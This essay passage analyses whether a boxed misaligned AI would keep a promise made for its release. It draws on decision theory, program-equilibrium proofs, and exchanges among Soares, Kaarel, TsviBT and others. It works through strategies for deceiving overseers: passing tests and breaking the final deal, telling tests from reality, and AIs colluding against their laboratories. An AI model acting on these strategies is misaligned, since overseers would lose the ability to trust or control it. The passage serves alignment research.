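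The AI could offer people tools for analysing its mind, or help them build safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people could not tell whether the tools worked. An AI of modest ability may be wrong about what it will later choose, and a very capable one could probably supply misleading tools and safeguards it can bypass. Yudkowsky and Soares are also sceptical of mathematical proofs of good behaviour, because they know of no theorem that anyone could prove about an AI in an unpredictable environment that would also mean, in ordinary terms, that the AI will be good for people.

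If people could see how an AI would decide, they could refuse to deal with AIs that would never pay. The larger benefit would be that the risk of refusal would give a reason to pay to AIs that would pay only if they had one.

### Two programs that can read each other

Computer scientists have worked out in detail the case where both sides have this ability. They use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

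In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If one player submits a program that defects instead, the other player's program defects too. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a harmless comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

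*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

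When FairBot plays another FairBot, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. They do cooperate, even though mutual defection seems just as consistent with that rule. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that if a system of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ stand for "there is a proof that". The definitions of the two programs give

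□A → B and □B → A.

So if there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate:

□(A and B) → (A and B).

The axioms are strong enough to prove this line, so by Löb's theorem they also prove "A and B" outright. Each program finds the proof, and both cooperate. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default, so the self-supporting argument works only for cooperation.

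The two FairBots could share no code and be written by different authors in different programming languages. They only need to search for proofs up to some sufficiently large length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved results of this kind in the proof assistant Lean, so a computer has checked every step. Programs could also simulate each other, an approach its proponents consider more robust, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). The simulations need some way to stop, because two programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish.

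FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which is a weakness from a selfish point of view because it could easily gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates, which Soares calls a "cooperate-rock".

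Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of someone who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly will not, and the host could "repay" it by infecting friends. Nobody feels obliged to do so, because what the host does has no effect on whether the virus mutates. PrudentBot likewise defects against unconditional cooperators, since they would cooperate whatever it did. A keeper who releases every AI that makes a promise is in the same position as the virus, because the release does not depend on whether the AI will keep its promise.

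### Why a person cannot take FairBot's part

FairBot can rely on its opponent because it can derive the opponent's choice from the opponent's code. A person cannot derive a neural network's choice by looking at the numbers inside it. Barasz and colleagues did not claim that their theorems apply directly to humans, whose ability to read each other bears "only the slightest analogy" to the exchange of source code. They called even the exchange of source code artificial, because it is perfectly reliable and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

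In one respect the keeper's task is easier than FairBot's. The AI pays after its release, when it already knows what the keeper did, so the two do not have to predict each other at the same time. The keeper only needs to read the AI, and the AI only needs to know that the keeper has done so, but this keeper cannot read the AI.

Duclaux and colleagues also analysed programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. They proved that if both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomizes are those of the ordinary game without code reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The theorem is about games in which both sides choose at once, but the same reasoning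 applies to the AI in its box. If the AI could replace its paying program with an identical-looking one that doesn't pay, the swap would be pure gain, because the keeper's decision would stay the same.

They give behavioural testing as an example. If the keeper sees only how the AI behaves on a set of test inputs, the AI can behave differently on every other input without being caught. Testing deters betrayal only if the AI cannot distinguish the real situation from a test.

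Their paper also describes a program similar to Soares's guessing keeper. It receives probabilities for which program it is facing, and it cooperates if the programs it can prove would cooperate have a high enough total probability. Unlike FairBot, it can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of those programs. Raising the threshold makes it more cautious but no better at recognising a defector. Still, the theorem requires deviations that leave no trace, so cooperation may survive if some betrayals can be detected.

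A commenter under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* thought Yudkowsky had once been more hopeful. Some fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that "smart" players would cooperate even with "dumb" ones in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because the dumb players would foresee any plan to defect. The commenter took this to mean that humans could also cooperate with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant dumb players who could still simulate their opponents faithfully, and that he had not realised the discussion was about humans. Another participant added that humanity cannot make its decision to build an AI depend on what the AI will do. If Yudkowsky's account of the old exchange is right, his condition for cooperation has not changed, and the disagreement was about whether humans meet it.

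### A single star system

Half the universe may be too much to ask, but people could do a great deal with a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources reachable from Earth. By the inequality in the last section, an AI whose goals are linear in resources has a reason to hand one over if there is more than a 10⁻²⁴ chance that the keeper would have stopped a traitor. The AI probably couldn't be sure enough to rule that out.

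Soares thinks a superintelligence could reach a probability of that size. Doing so requires about 75 independent coin tosses' worth of evidence (strictly, about 80). He believes a superintelligence could collect that much if it were willing to use a star's worth of resources to study how humans work. A keeper who looks in the wrong place leaves traces, and the AI may have watched it happen or have brain scans. He attributes people's belief that such probabilities are unattainable to the limits of human minds.

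The coin tosses have to be independent, though, which is a weak point. If all the evidence about the keeper depends on one theory of how human minds work, the AI cannot be more certain of its conclusion than of the theory. A 10⁻²⁴ chance of error is a severe standard for any theory, because it leaves no room for an unnoticed fault in the AI's records or reasoning.

Soares is less sure that an AI would refuse to pay a tiny share of the universe than that it would refuse to pay half, and says "maybe my numbers and arguments are wrong somewhere". *If Anyone Builds It* is more definite and rules out payment "even in small quantities". One commenter accepts Soares's argument against large payments but not against tiny ones. The commenter thinks it somewhat likely that misaligned AIs would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living people want, though perhaps after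 killing a great many of them in a struggle for control.

### What the theory supplies and what Soares adds

FDT does supply the central step, that paying gains the AI nothing if the keeper would have released it anyway. Whether real keepers would do so is a factual question outside FDT's scope. The stronger conclusion, that the AI will not pay even a tiny amount, also depends on how much the AI can find out afterwards, what it values, and whether it will still deal with people after its release.

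Whether the AI later finds out which kind of keeper it had matters most when it has promised little. Suppose an AI promises 1 per cent of its gain to its keeper, who could equally be any of 100 people. Ten of them can read the AI and would release it only if it would pay them. The other 90 would release anything. If the AI never finds out which kind of keeper it had, it does best to pay in every case. It then keeps 99 per cent of V, whereas never paying would give it an average of 90 per cent, because the ten readers would not release it. If it can find out, it can pay the readers and cheat the guessers, as the car dealer does, and its average rises to 99.9 per cent. (This assumes that the readers do not mind how it treats the guessers.) But cheating raises its expected gain only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that its keeper was a guesser. If it had promised half, finding out would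 not make the guessers worse off, because the AI would not have paid them anyway.

An updateless agent may have a reason to pay even after learning that its partner could not have predicted it. Suppose a keeper picks at random from twenty ways of examining an AI, only one of which would reveal its whole plan. The AI promises to pay 1 per cent in return for its release. Once free, it learns that the keeper picked one of the nineteen useless examinations, so nothing it planned could have kept it locked up.

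But the useful examination would have revealed a plan to pay only if the keeper drew it, and the keeper could refuse any AI with such a plan. An AI that plans to pay whatever the draw always gets out, and keeps 99 per cent of V. One that plans to pay selectively gets out nineteen times in twenty, for an average of at most 95 per cent. An agent that judges its policy from before the draw will therefore pay, even if it knows that the keeper drew a useless examination. It would not pay in that case if it had promised half of V. Soares's argument therefore works only if the keeper looked in the wrong place and, by the AI's starting beliefs, had almost no chance of looking in the right one.

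It isn't settled how far back those starting beliefs should go. One commenter under Soares's post has some hope for a version of UDT that goes "all the way back" to a point where the agent does not yet know which agent it is, but adds that the idea may be crazy.

An AI whose goals are linear in resources has reason to keep even a single star system. Diminishing returns do not necessarily change this much. An AI that values resources in proportion to their square root loses half as much by giving up the last star system, so it needs only one more bit of evidence that the keeper is guessing before it refuses. But an AI that one galaxy could satisfy would lose almost nothing by leaving people a star, so even a tiny chance that the keeper could read it might be enough to make it keep the deal. Soares concedes that such goals would improve the odds, but still guesses that people would get nothing.

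The argument also assumes a single release after which people have no power over the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the last round of a repeated game, and to the European powers that broke their treaties with Native Americans once they had no retaliation to fear. If the laboratory released the AI in stages and could stop after the first broken promise, the AI would have an ordinary reason to keep its word until the final stage. The question does not arise if the AI does its part of the deal before people do theirs, because the AI then has no promise left to break.

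### Whether a partner who could check would need the bargain

Soares argues that if people did learn to read an AI well enough to make the deal work, they would have no use for the deal. "This AI will do good things for people because of a bargain" is a more complicated property of a mind than "this AI will do good things for people". Anyone who can verify the first should be able to verify the second, and could build an AI that does good things for people without a bargain.

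Soares imagines that people could use even an untrustworthy AI. They would keep the paperclip-maker suspended unless it wrote the code of a new AI that they could see would turn 0.1 per cent of the universe into paperclips and use the rest as humanity would want on reflection. If it refused, they would store it and try another. A commenter objects that all the AIs people might try could have the same policy of refusing anything worse than an even split, and that people with a competitor close behind could not keep trying new ones for long.

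A keeper who could read the AI would still face other difficulties, such as specifying what the AI has promised. Soares gives the example of a person who asks for half the universe in diamonds and explains that a diamond is carbon atoms in a tetrahedral pattern. Even this request is far too vague for the AI to carry out as the person intends, and human wellbeing is much harder to define than diamonds.

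The same commenter also considers competition between AIs. In the example, a laboratory demands half the universe in return for releasing an AI that wants paperclips, and a rival laboratory will soon release an AI that wants staples. If the two AIs can read each other, the first can refuse its laboratory's terms and let the second take over, in return for the second turning three quarters of the universe into paperclips. Both AIs do better than if the first had accepted, and people get nothing. The commenter still concludes that small bargains could work if the AI cannot manipulate people and they can fully understand its mind when it tries to be legible.

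Soares thinks that reading an AI this well would probably amount to solving alignment, though he is not certain. In *Logical Decision Theories*, a short reply on LessWrong, Noosphere89 (2022) argues that much less might be enough. The argument relies on research into "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to get an AI to report truthfully what it knows. Noosphere89 suggests that a narrow form of this, which works on some questions and some networks, could create the link between the AI's later choice and the keeper's decision. Noosphere89 also assumes that AI will not improve itself too fast for people to follow, and that an AI would find it harder to escape from confinement than Soares thinks. The reply contains little argument for these views, and readers voted it down.

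The arithmetic gives the suggestion more support than the post does. If people want an AI that is good without any bargain, a check that misses 95 per cent of bad AIs is almost useless for making sure they have one. The check is more useful in a bargain, because an AI that expects to be checked may change its plans. If the check would catch this AI 5 per cent of the time when it planned to cheat, and would never fail it when it planned to keep its promise, the AI has a reason to keep any promise that requires giving up less than 5 per cent of its gain. Partial verification could therefore support a modest bargain long before anyone could verify an AI that needs none. But the 5 per cent has to be the AI's own estimate of the chance that the check would catch it. A check that reliably exposes one design in twenty, but never this one, gives this AI no reason to keep its promise.

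## The view that an honest agent keeps its word even to partners who cannot read it

Soares's argument concerns an AI that would say anything to get out, whereas an AI that never lies can promise to pay only if it is really going to. Kaarel's plan in *Honorable AI* relies on this difference. The people in the plan are much worse at predicting the AI than the driver is at predicting the hitchhiker, but Kaarel thinks the AI might keep its promise to them anyway.

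Kaarel is tentative about all this and would prefer a very long ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the comments, Kaarel calls the plan silly but knows of no better concrete proposal for how people could make a non-human AI that would end the present danger.

### The deal

People first make or find an AI that is about as intelligent as a person and keeps its promises even in extreme situations. It must also be able to improve itself quickly and carefully enough to take over the world. They tell it that humanity is probably about to lose control to some other AI, and they ask it to promise two things. For 1,000 years, it would destroy all attempts to build AGI and otherwise disturb human life as little as possible. It would then divide the universe into halves with roughly equal resources, move to one half with its own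 kind, and leave the other to humanity. If it agrees, they connect it to the outside world and stop trying to restrict it.

Kaarel wants the AI to be near human level when it promises. A much less capable AI would have to change a great deal before it could carry out the task, and the later version would probably not feel bound by the promise. A much more capable AI would probably outwit the people in some way they had not thought of. It would also be more likely to see them as a mechanism that hands over the world to anything that says yes, which is how Soares's AI sees its keeper. Kaarel agrees that some minds think like this, but believes that other fairly natural minds do not.

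Kaarel does not expect asking for a promise to expose dishonest AIs, since they will say yes too. Kaarel also does not expect most honourable AIs to do much for people unprompted. The promise gives an honourable AI its reason to help, so people have to be fairly sure the AI is honourable before they ask.

### From honesty to a kept promise

The argument starts with an agent that never lies and never tries to forget a fact or confuse itself about it so that it can later say something false without technically lying. Kaarel thinks this trait is not too uncommon in people and that anyone who wants it can have it.

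The agent also has a strong ability to make commitments. If there is something it could do, it can turn itself into an agent that will do it, and it can tell whether it has succeeded. Kaarel thinks this ability is rarer than honesty and harder to achieve, especially if the commitment has to last through a million years of learning and growth.

Suppose someone asks this agent for the promise, gives it time to change itself, and will free it only if it says yes. The agent cannot falsely say yes, so it must either say yes truthfully or say no and lose the deal. It prefers the deal, so it changes itself so that it will keep the promise, then truthfully says yes and later does what it said.

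On its own, this reasoning would make honest agents easy to exploit. A kidnapper with a gun could demand half of everything the agent will ever earn, and the agent would rather agree sincerely than be shot. Kaarel therefore adds that the agent should consider what policy it would want others to know it had before they approached it. A good policy rejects some unfair deals even when accepting them would be better for the agent than refusing, so that nobody has a reason to make such threats. Kaarel thinks that a demand for half the universe is fair, or close enough for the AI to negotiate.

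An AI might still see the offer as a threat, because in Kaarel's main version people make it to a copy of an AI from a simulated world and may delete the copy if it refuses. Some honest agents might feel free to lie under such pressure, and others might refuse the offer on principle. Kaarel replies that the people making the offer are not the ones endangering the AI's world, and that they could let the copy live out its life if it refused or look for an AI that does not mind having temporary copies. On this account, people would be looking for a more specific kind of honest AI.

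### Announcing a policy to strangers

Kaarel gives another reason for an agent to keep its word to partners who cannot predict it, and this reason does not assume that the agent never lies to anyone. Such partners might still make useful offers if they expected the agent to honour them. The agent would therefore like to announce that it will deal honourably with anyone who makes it an offer, even someone who cannot read its mind.

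If the agent made the announcement without meaning it, it would be lying about its own policy, and agents that do this find it hard to think and plan together. Kaarel points out that even the discussion under the post would be hopeless if the participants were lying about what they would do. So the agent wants to make the announcement truthfully, which it can do only by becoming an agent that honours such offers.

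The argument's weak point is that an agent may be able to tell its peers the truth and lie to strangers. Kaarel acknowledges this, and hopes that the argument works for some natural kinds of community. If the agent can keep the two audiences apart, it can lie safely because the partner can't check the announcement. If it can't, its choice depends on how much it would lose by lying. If its peers would find out, and it would then lose cooperation worth 10 per cent of its gain from the deal, it has a reason to keep promises that require it to give up less than 10 per cent of that gain. That reason would be too weak to make it keep a promise of half the universe, and a superintelligence that already controls the world may not need peers at all.

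Kaarel's main example avoids the problem of two audiences. Researchers run many simulated worlds in which societies of AIs evolve without knowing that anything exists outside them. The AIs discuss what they would do in strange situations, just as people discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, and the researchers read what they write. Because the researchers read the same words as the other AIs, an AI that is honest with its own kind is also honest with the researchers, even if it has no general scruple about lying to less intelligent beings.

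### The traveller who talks to himself

To show that this resembles the hitchhiker's situation, Kaarel changes the original story a little at a time. At first the driver can tell from tiny movements of the traveller's face whether he would pay, before they have spoken. Then she reads his face from far away through binoculars, without his knowing she is there, and drives up only if she is quite sure he would pay.

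Next, the traveller passes the time by saying aloud, honestly, what he would do in situations like this one. The driver listens through a long-range microphone and predicts his choice from what he says. If she is as accurate as before, Kaarel sees no reason for him to act differently in town.

Finally, Kaarel makes the driver an imperfect judge of people. She hears the traveller explain his principles and parts of his policy. Some people would lie even when they seemed to be alone, but she can usually tell. There may be many people in the desert and she may be able to help only one, so she passes over anyone she is unsure about.

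In Kaarel's story, the driver first watches the traveller through binoculars and relies on involuntary signs. When she switches to a microphone, she moves from reading his mind to judging his behaviour, because he can shape what he says. She now depends on his being honest with himself. If he suspected that someone was listening, he would have a reason to say what the listener wanted to hear. Kaarel rules this out by keeping the driver hidden.

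Like the very cautious laboratory discussed earlier, a driver who predicts imperfectly can still give the traveller a strong reason to pay if she is far less likely to pick up travellers who would cheat. But she gives no such reason to a traveller who sincerely holds good principles in the desert and abandons them in town, because over the microphone he sounds just like someone who will pay.

### Finding an honourable AI

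People who want to use the plan need a way to choose which AI to ask. Kaarel imagines them producing AIs until one passes a set of tests, then making the offer to that one. They would read something like each AI's essays on Parfit's hitchhiker, and reject the AI if it had not thought carefully about keeping promises in strange circumstances or if they doubted its honesty. They would also look at its record of keeping promises.

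This works only if significantly fewer dishonourable AIs than honourable ones pass. Kaarel guesses that at least one in 10¹⁰ human-level creatures from randomly chosen planets would be honourable enough. Kaarel assumes that one planet in a hundred produces creatures with at least human standards of integrity, and that about one person in 10⁸ would qualify. Though this probability is very small, Kaarel calls honour "natural" because it is much more likely than other traits people might want in an AI, such as human values or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction).

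Because so few candidates are honourable, the tests must almost never pass a dishonourable one. If one in 10¹⁰ is honourable and always passes, and one in a million of the rest passes by mistake, about 10,000 impostors will pass for each honourable AI. To be 90 per cent sure of an AI that passed, people would need tests that let through no more than about one impostor in 90 billion. If one candidate in a hundred were honourable, the test that makes one mistake in a million would pass about 10,000 honourable AIs for each impostor. This supports Kaarel's view that the main difficulty is producing honourable AIs rather than improving the tests.

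The calculation also assumes that the impostors are not trying to pass as honourable. An AI that knows people are looking for honourable AIs has a reason to write the essays they hope to see. Kaarel would discard any simulated world whose inhabitants had worked this out. But keeping them ignorant may mean leaving human material out of their world, which could make them less capable and harder to understand. Today's language models have not been kept ignorant, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including discussions of how to test AIs.

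Competition between AIs would make things worse. If people had several AIs that seemed honourable, they might ask each how much of the universe it would leave them and choose the best offer. A dishonourable AI can offer any amount because it won't keep its word, so choosing the best offer would tend to select dishonourable AIs.

One commenter doubts that essays are good evidence, because people often write them for status and know little about what they would really do. The commenter would instead study whether an AI takes its own ideas seriously. Researchers would identify many kinds of behaviour that an AI shows in normal situations and sincerely says it would show in strange ones, then put it in the strange ones and check whether it behaves as it said. AIs suit this better than people, because researchers can run the same AI thousands of times without it remembering earlier trials. This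 would be much better evidence than essays, but only if the AI does not know it is being tested. Researchers also cannot offer an AI real control of the universe to see whether it gives half back, so they would have to extrapolate from smaller temptations.

### TsviBT's objections

A commenter called TsviBT doubts that this general kind of honour is natural except in minds with very limited abilities. TsviBT thinks it is more advantageous, and therefore more natural, to be "honest with minds who can tell if you're being honest" and dishonest with the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares's car dealer follows the same rule by being honest with mechanics and dishonest with ordinary buyers.

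TsviBT also doubts that honour towards everyone is desirable. He asks Kaarel to imagine "Baby-Eaters", aliens whose way of life involves eating babies. If they wanted a promise from him and he could trick them, he thinks he probably should, because breaking the promise could reduce baby-eating. He would generally keep his commitments to people, but because of his values, with little decision theory involved. He did once go back on a significant commitment after thinking it over, and believes that the people he would want to cooperate with would still be open to working with him if they knew enough about what happened.

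He therefore describes a policy that he thinks could well be correct, in which an agent is honourable among its own kind and, if less intelligent aliens are watching, acts as though its honour extended to everyone. When it becomes wiser, it reviews its promises to the aliens and drops some of them. TsviBT suggests that human-level agents who are all very alike might sincerely describe their honour to one another in general terms, because it has always worked among them. An outsider could learn little from such talk about how they would treat outsiders.

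Kaarel answers that a wiser agent could lose its honour in two ways. It might stop being honest in new dealings with strangers who cannot read it, or it might also break promises it has already made. Only the second would ruin the plan, and Kaarel thinks it is less likely. TsviBT agrees that the second is a stronger claim but still finds it quite likely, because he thinks an agent should probably break its commitments to Baby-Eaters.

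Even if wiser agents abandon old promises, Kaarel thinks the AI might finish its work before it becomes that wise. A very able person who ran 100 times faster and could copy themselves might get AI banned within a year. The deal could also forbid the AI to improve itself much during its 1,000 years of work. TsviBT says this might change his mind, but only by making the plan depend even more on getting an AI at specifically human level, which he expects to be very difficult.

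TsviBT then asks whether a human in the AI's place would keep an agreement. Suppose Kaarel has made an agreement with an AI that wants paperclips and has set aside a solar system for it. On reflection, Kaarel realises that taking the solar system back would not undo any of the benefits of the agreement, and that every reasonable agent would approve of doing so.

Kaarel's partial answer is that some commitments are not like contracts. A person can commit to becoming a circus artist or taking over the family business by changing what they care about, and they then don't keep checking whether the arrangement still benefits them. TsviBT replies that an agent needs such a drastic method partly because its abilities are limited, and that a more competent agent could make a verifiable commitment without rebuilding itself. He also thinks that changing oneself for another's sake is beautiful and important,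 but that it belongs to relationships where people want to grow together and has little to do with bargains between parties who are not friends.

The exchange provides some evidence about how common such honour is, from two people who have thought about the problem more than most. Kaarel says that the plan would look much worse if nobody could identify a person who would keep this promise to aliens, and believes that some investigation would make this possible. But there is no particular person whom Kaarel would trust with more than 90 per cent confidence to make the promise and keep it. Kaarel would not make it either, at least not without a year or more of preparation, and would tell the aliens so. TsviBT is not sure that he has the trait or that he should.

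### Honour as a human accident

TsviBT keeps his word to people because he values doing so, and an AI might have similar values. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that an AI is unlikely to have them, because of how people developed a sense of honour.

The argument starts from the standard explanation, which is that keeping promises is useful among people who will deal with each other again. A perfectly selfish person would keep only the promises that affected their reputation enough to matter. Genes for such a precise calculation would have been hard to evolve, because the benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve and worked well enough. People therefore sometimes keep promises that bring them no benefit, and a few have chosen death over dishonour.

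An AI could get the same practical benefit in another way, for instance by calculating when breaking a promise would hurt it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers during training, would find the same shortcut as evolution. They expect a strange result even if developers trained an AI to keep deals and the training had some lasting effect. Evolution gave people appetites that helped them survive and reproduce, and people ended up wanting ice cream. An AI trained to keep deals might likewise end up with a preference related to promises that it could satisfy better without people.

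Human honour also has limits. Promises appear in the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of features that all or nearly all cultures share, but keeping deals with strangers and foreigners does not. In the eighteenth century the East India Company offered to make Mir Jafar, a military commander, the ruler of Bengal, but the Company soon ruled Bengal itself. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other rulers have rewarded their foreign supporters generously. The bargain with an AI would still test honour between strangers with very unequal power, where it has often failed among people.

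The argument about evolution is strongest against the idea that any intelligent mind will develop honour on its own. It is weaker against the idea that an AI trained on human writing will develop it, because such an AI does not have to learn honour from scratch. People have described, praised and argued about honour at great length, and training rewards the AI for predicting what they wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this. They expect that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but that this honourable part will lose control as the AI becomes superintelligent.

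Kaarel's estimate is partly compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If only one human-level creature in 10¹⁰ is honourable enough, an AI that nobody selected for honour will almost certainly lack it. Kaarel also expects direct training to fail in at least one important case, where an AI becomes capable through open-ended practice at mathematics and programming and developers then train it on tests of integrity. Kaarel thinks such an AI would overwhelmingly fail to act honourably when it mattered, even if it looked honourable in the tests. Kaarel disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about whether people could learn to produce honourable AIs if they had a century or more to work on it.

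Yudkowsky and Soares think honour is an accident, but they still consider it important. They object even to falsely promising ChatGPT money for a better answer, though they think it probably isn't conscious. In their view, people should deal fairly with anything that can make agreements. They hold themselves to this standard as a matter of ethics, and do not expect a superintelligence to share it.

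### What developers say they want

Some developers are trying to train honesty into their models. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic describes Claude in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text Claude was trained on. It also thinks encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly the opposite, that an AI will work very differently from a person, although they are writing about a superintelligence and Anthropic is writing about the models it trains now.

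Anthropic treats honesty separately among these values. According to a passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, honesty matters for Claude partly because it is a core part of human ethics and partly because of Claude's position and influence in society. The second reason could apply to an AI even if human honour is an evolutionary accident, because people have their own reasons to want an influential AI to tell the truth.

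OpenAI publishes a similar document, the *Model Spec* (2025), for the models in its products. In it, the company describes its aim as creating models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document its formal framework for how models should behave.

These documents record developers' aims, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The constitution also does not cover some specialised models. Experiments are a better guide to whether models keep their promises.

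Kaarel's argument requires an AI that can bind its future self as well as one that is honest, so even complete success in training honesty would not be enough. An honest AI without this ability would have to answer the laboratory's question with "no" or "I don't know", and Kaarel would give the aliens much the same answer. An AI that lacked the ability but said yes would be dishonest or mistaken about itself.

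The exceptions in an honesty code matter too. The code that thezvi describes following is stricter than most people's, but it allows exceptions for words that everybody knows have stopped meaning anything, and for games such as Diplomacy in which the players have agreed to allow lies. These exceptions are sensible for a person, but an AI might apply the first to the laboratory's question, reasoning that everyone knows a boxed AI will say yes whatever it intends. Kaarel accepts that an honest agent may lie in some very extreme circumstances, provided that this bargain is not one of them. Developers would have to ensure in advance that the AI did not treat the bargain as an exception, though no AI has yet faced this situation.

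### Where decision theory comes in

The central step of Kaarel's argument does not need FDT. A causal decision theorist that could not lie, but could change its own future decisions, would also, before answering, turn itself into an agent that keeps its word, because the change would cause its release. It would later pay because it had become that kind of agent. MacIntosh had this kind of change in mind when he asked whether an agent had really altered its preferences.

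An FDT agent that cannot lie also has a reason to pay, even if the laboratory understands nothing about its mind, because the agent can predict its own behavior and truthfully report it. Suppose the laboratory asks each AI whether it will pay and releases only those that say yes. A liar gets out whether or not it plans to pay, so it has no reason to pay. But if an AI cannot lie and knows what it will do, planning to break the deal means saying no and staying locked up. For this AI a_K is 1 and a_B is 0, so it has a reason to keep any promise that leaves it with some of the gain.

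The AI does not have to know itself perfectly. Suppose it would foresee four out of five of its own betrayals and say no, but sincerely and wrongly say yes in the fifth. Then a_B is 0.2, and it has a reason to keep a promise even if doing so takes up to 80 per cent of its gain.

FDT does not, however, give the AI a reason to be honest with this laboratory. If the AI could drop its honesty before answering without the laboratory or anyone else who mattered to it noticing, it would do better to drop it, say yes and keep everything. Kaarel's argument about announcements, which uses the kind of reasoning about policies that FDT and UDT recommend, offers a reason to stay honest, but only if the AI would lose more by lying than by keeping its promise. With an AI that loses nothing by deceiving people, the laboratory has to rely on honesty that the AI values for its own sake, which must come from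 its training or its origins.

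## Whether a guess from past behaviour depends on the AI's decision

Soares and Kaarel disagree about partners who judge an AI by its past behaviour. Soares thinks such a partner would have done the same whatever the AI was going to do, while Kaarel thinks the traveller should pay even a driver who has only heard him talk. For an FDT agent, the question is whether the partner's choice subjunctively depends on the agent's decision or merely tends to match it.

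### MacAskill's predictors

The philosopher Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their algorithm. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might know how the agent has acted before. Or she might paint a box the agent's favourite colour, knowing the agent will struggle not to pick it up. MacAskill thinks FDT would treat all of these as mere statistical correlations and recommend taking both boxes. He considers this a failure because the intuition for taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

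Soares is right about the laboratory if MacAskill is right about what FDT recommends. A laboratory that releases an AI because the AI has kept its promises so far knows only how it has acted before.

Abram Demski, who defends FDT and UDT, replied to MacAskill. Demski shares some of the concern, but is not sure that an agent should take one box when the predictor's methods are so weak. Demski suggests that a functional decision theorist could take one box only in versions of Newcomb's problem where the prediction depends on the output of the agent's procedure, and not where the agent's choice is only evidence about the prediction. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its original motivation. That objection matters for choosing between decision theories, but the laboratory only needs to know what an AI that follows FDT will do.

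The difference between MacAskill's examples of nationality and past conduct also matters here. Nobody decides their nationality, but past conduct results from decisions made by the same procedure that will make the next one.

### One policy, two situations

Let f be the AI's policy, a function that takes what the AI observes and returns "keep" or "break". The laboratory has watched the AI in some earlier deals with little at stake, so it has seen f(earlier cases). If the AI kept all of those deals, the laboratory releases it, relying on f(final deal), which the laboratory has not seen.

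Demski also treats decisions as functions of what the agent knows, in reply to a sandwich puzzle from MacAskill. MacAskill imagines that he expects to prefer avocado to hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus. A theory that judges choices by his prior beliefs seems to recommend avocado. Demski replies that liking hummus and liking avocado are separate information states, and that the best policy according to those prior beliefs is to choose whichever filling he turns out to like. So an updateless agent can still act differently in situations it can tell apart.

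Suppose first that the AI has no memory of previous deals and that the final deal looks exactly like the 20 earlier ones. Then f receives the same input every time and returns the same output, so the laboratory's guess from past behaviour depends on the AI's decision. The AI has promised half of V, its gain from release, and could make 0.1 per cent of V by cheating in each earlier deal. It ends up with 50 per cent of V if f returns "keep", but makes only 2 per cent and stays locked up if f returns "break". An FDT agent therefore keeps the deal. A causal decision theorist would keep it too, because the current deal is probably one of the first 20, and cheating in any of those would cause the laboratory to refuse release.

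If the AI can tell the final deal from the earlier ones, it can choose a separate output for each situation, which gives it four possible policies.

| Earlier deals | Final deal | Released? | AI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | Yes | 50% of V |
| Keep | Break | Yes | 100% of V |
| Break | Keep | No | 2% of V |
| Break | Break | No | 2% of V |

Even if the AI chooses its whole policy in advance, as UDT recommends, the best policy is to keep the earlier deals and break the final one. As long as the AI keeps the earlier deals, the laboratory releases it whatever it does in the final one, so a_K and a_B are both 1. A LessWrong commenter describes the same strategy for people, who would argue for one-boxing all their lives and even one-box when the stakes are low, "but ultimately two box at the first critical try".

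An AI may also tell the situations apart imperfectly. Suppose it always recognises the final deal, but has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking any earlier deal for the final one. If it breaks every deal that looks final, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting through one trial without cheating, but slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 69. If we ignore the small gains from cheating in trials, an AI that promised half of V does better by keeping every deal when the laboratory runs at least 69 trials. If it promised 1 per cent of V, two trials are enough. If the chance of a mistake is only 0.1 per cent per trial, the laboratory needs 693 trials to make keeping a promise of half the better choice.

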